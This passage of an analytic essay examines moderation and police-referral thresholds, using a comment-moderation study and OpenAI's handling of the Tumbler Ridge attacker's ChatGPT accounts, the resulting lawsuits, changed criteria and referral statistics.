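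The difference also comes entirely from just four comments, the only ones on which the software and the moderators disagreed. One was a doxxing comment that the software published and the moderator blocked, and 78% of users wanted to leave it up. Without that comment, the gap would shrink from about ten points to five. Barnoy's confidence interval of 9 to 11 points is narrow because so many users took part, but it doesn't account for how much the result might change with ten different comments.

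If the moderators' decisions were all correct, the software would have let through three of the five violations. A moderator checked those three after publication, so the system as a whole didn't miss them, but readers could see them until then. Barnoy warns against treating moderators as a gold standard, because they apply company policy and manage legal and commercial risks that ordinary users don't have to consider.

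The reasons users gave are more useful for interpreting a violation category. In 35% of the decisions to leave a comment up, the user considered it toxic but not toxic enough to remove. When users decided to remove a comment, they chose the same category as the study only 51% of the time. The decision to keep or remove a comment therefore doesn't show whether the person agreed with its category. If a record contains only "hate speech, approved", a reviewer can't tell whether the moderator thought the category was wrong or the comment was too mild to block.

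The study has several other limits. Users saw no usernames, headlines or earlier comments in the thread, and they were volunteers who mostly picked their reasons from a list. OpenWeb ran the survey and paid modest research expenses. The data include only comments that a moderator reviewed, so they can't show the software's errors on the rest. The moderators may have known whether the software had published or held a comment, which could have influenced their decisions.

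### What OpenAI has acknowledged about Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the victims were the attacker's mother and stepbrother, an educational assistant and five students. CP24's *B.C. pursuing legal action against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

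OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister:

1. In June 2025, an automated system detected the account.
2. Human reviewers considered whether the user had violated OpenAI's policies and whether to tell the police.
3. OpenAI banned the account for a violation. It didn't contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".
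4. After the attacker's name became public in February 2026, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account, and told the police about it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised in writing for the failure to alert the police.

According to this version of events, the classifier flagged the first account, its user really was dangerous, and the case reached people who had the authority to act. A better-calibrated score would probably have made no difference, because the reviewers had already accepted that the user broke the rules and still had to judge what the user might do next.

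The second account shows a different weakness. OpenAI's system for finding banned users who open new accounts failed to identify this user, so anyone reviewing the second account would have seen a history without the earlier ban. It isn't clear whether the classifier missed anything there, because O'Leary didn't mention whether the account triggered any flags.

### What the lawsuits allege

Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). They argue that OpenAI should have called the police when it closed the account. In a separate claim, the mother of a wounded 12-year-old girl alleges on her behalf that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of long-range planning for a mass-casualty attack (CBC News, *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*).

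British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on September 21. The province wants compensation and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, quotes its assertion that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." (The RCMP is Canada's national police force.)

| Question | OpenAI's account | Allegations in the lawsuits |
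|---|---|---|
| What did the software find? | It detected an account that violated policy | It flagged violent misuse |
| What did staff conclude? | They found no credible and imminent planning | Safety staff recommended calling the police, and company leaders didn't act |
| What happened to the account? | OpenAI banned it and later found a second one | OpenAI deactivated it without permanently blocking the user, who carried on with another |
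| Could a call have prevented the attack? | Altman apologised that OpenAI didn't make one | A single call could have prevented it |

No court had tested the families' claims when the province announced its own plans to sue, according to Q107's *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. The allegation about staff recommendations comes from *Wall Street Journal* reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tech Times UK. The conversations themselves would be better evidence of what reviewers knew, but the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give them to the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

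Some of the two sides' claims are compatible. An attack planned eight months ahead is not imminent. If the attacker's conversations in June 2025 revealed such a plan, reviewers could have recognised it as credible and still concluded that it fell short of OpenAI's standard. The dispute would then be about both whether the standard was reasonable and whether staff applied it correctly.

### One threshold for a ban and another for the police

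A violation of OpenAI's usage policies on its service is enough for a ban. Those policies cover threats, intimidation and weapons development, among other things. OpenAI refers people to the police based on what they might do elsewhere, and it says that most bans for violence involve only the company and the user.

The standard for a referral is higher. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes earlier published wording that required reviewers to find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The standard is higher partly because a police visit can't be undone, while a wrongly banned user can appeal and perhaps get the account back.

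The forum flags posts at a score of 0.70 and blocks them at 0.95. A referral threshold isn't simply a higher point on the same scale, because even a score of 0.99 for violence isn't evidence that an attack is close. To judge whether one is, a reviewer needs facts that a category flag doesn't contain, as a comparison between the brick post and an invented chatbot conversation shows.

| | The brick post | A long description of a shooting |
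|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.86 for threats | 0.99 for violence |
| Specificity | One act against one car | Detailed, but possibly fiction |
| Target | Dan's windscreen | No named person or place |
| Timing | The next time Dan blocks the drive | None |
| Means | A brick | A gun, which the user may or may not have |

The brick post is more specific about target, timing and means, but the likely result is a broken windscreen. The other text has a higher score and no clear target. Its author could be a novelist, a frightened student or somebody preparing to kill people. The label "violence" doesn't show which, though a reviewer might tell from the surrounding conversation or from months of earlier conversations.

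Some of the missing facts may not be in the conversation. A chatbot company usually can't find out whether a user owns a gun or has already threatened a classmate, while the police may be able to. This is a good argument for a lower referral threshold, because a report could let the police combine two pieces of evidence that look weak on their own. It also means the company can't settle the question by building a better text classifier.

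### How OpenAI changed its criteria

O'Leary wrote in the February letter that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user who is planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if the account were discovered today.

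OpenAI sent the letter 16 days after the attack, but O'Leary dated the work with experts on the criteria to "several months ago". If the looser criteria were already in force before the attack, a recheck of old bans might have led to a referral, but the letter doesn't mention one. A pipeline normally applies a new threshold only to new items, so a case that staff closed under the old one stays closed unless somebody looks for it.

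OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence. By April 2026, it was sending cases with signs of serious real-world harm to a more thorough investigation, in which staff use structured criteria to assess the risk.

Further changes followed on October 30. ChatGPT will be able to end conversations when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Both measures could add entries to a user's record. If three ended chats and a paused account all come from the same classifier, they could be the same mistake repeated, but a reviewer might count them as four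 warning signs.

### What 200 referrals can and can't show

On October 30, OpenAI also said that its police referrals, more than 200 of them in the third quarter of 2026, were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI didn't give the countries involved, the number of arrests, a figure for any earlier quarter, or the number of users or conversations behind the referrals.

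Two invented companies show why the count alone isn't enough:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 200 | 200 |
| Referrals about real plans | 120 | 4 |
| Real plans that it didn't refer | 10 | 300 |
| Precision | 60% | 2% |
| Miss rate | 8% | 99% |

Both could announce 200 referrals. An increase to 400 the next quarter would be just as hard to interpret, since it could come from more violence, more users, better detection or looser criteria. OpenAI has loosened its criteria, so its count would probably be higher than in 2025 even if users behaved as before.

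OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused the farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

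Based on those dates, his detention began around June 20. OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter, so it can't be one of the 200. It is an example of what a referral can lead to, but it isn't evidence of how often the third-quarter referrals were justified.

Precision would be hard to measure even with full access to the files. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or there may never have been a plan. Whether the police made an arrest doesn't prove whether the report was correct. Police could still record more informative facts, such as whether they found a weapon, a named victim or earlier threats.

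Misses are even harder to count. After an attack, a company can check whether the attacker had an account, as OpenAI did in February, but many plans never lead to an attack. The company could have a separate team recheck a random sample of the cases reviewers decided not to refer, along with some accounts the software never flagged. This would reveal where reviewers misapplied the criteria, though it couldn't show which users were dangerous.

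OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of conversations that ChatGPT ended.

### The cost of a false report

If a company reports users to the police too readily, it harms innocent people who write violent fiction, ask about attacks in the news or vent about relatives. A mistaken report could bring armed officers to someone's door, or show the police private conversations about an illness or a marriage. People with violent thoughts might also stop discussing them, and the company would lose a chance to direct them to help.

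Planned attacks are so rare among hundreds of millions of users that even an accurate process could produce many false reports for every real one, as the base-rate calculation shows. Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate the actual proportion of false reports.

The Brazilian case also shows that investigators' interpretation of a conversation can depend on which text the company sends. The farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they had to interpret half of a conversation. A hypothetical message such as "I'd do it on Sunday, when he's asleep" could be a plan, or the user's next line in a story that the chatbot had just continued. Anyone who passes on a flagged conversation should include both sides, where the law allows.

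Some people want governments to set the reporting threshold. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, said cases like Tumbler Ridge show the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. The B.C. government (2026) has called for Canada-wide standards with clear reporting thresholds.

A legal duty to report would make it harder for a company to stay silent when a report might embarrass it. But if the law punished only failures to report, companies would have a strong reason to report every doubtful case. The police, like the forum's moderators, would then have a long queue of mostly false alarms and no reliable way to tell which reports were urgent. A workable law would probably need to specify the facts that justify a report and require companies to publish how many of their reports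 proved useful.

### Judging the June 2025 decision fairly

The warning seems obvious in hindsight, but the reviewers in June 2025 didn't know which account would turn out to matter. Suppose 2,000 accounts had looked about equally worrying to them, and one of those users later killed people. Given what the reviewers knew, the chance that this account belonged to the future attacker would have been 1 in 2,000.

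That doesn't automatically excuse staying silent. The same calculation that sets a threshold for flags would justify referring all 2,000 accounts if a missed attack were more than 1,999 times as bad as a false report and a report would reliably prevent the attack. Some people would accept 1,999 unnecessary police investigations to prevent a school shooting, and others would object. If a report had only a one in ten chance of preventing the attack, the attack would have to be about 20,000 times as bad as a false report. The province's claim that one call could have prevented the killings therefore matters a great deal, and it depends on what the police would have done eight months beforehand.

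A fair assessment would use the conversations, the written criteria and the way OpenAI treated similar accounts at the time. If safety staff recommended calling the police in June 2025, as British Columbia alleges, that would be especially strong evidence, because they would have done so before anyone knew the outcome. It would be stronger still if they rarely made such recommendations. OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today is weaker evidence about the original decision, because OpenAI was applying newer criteria and already knew about the attack.
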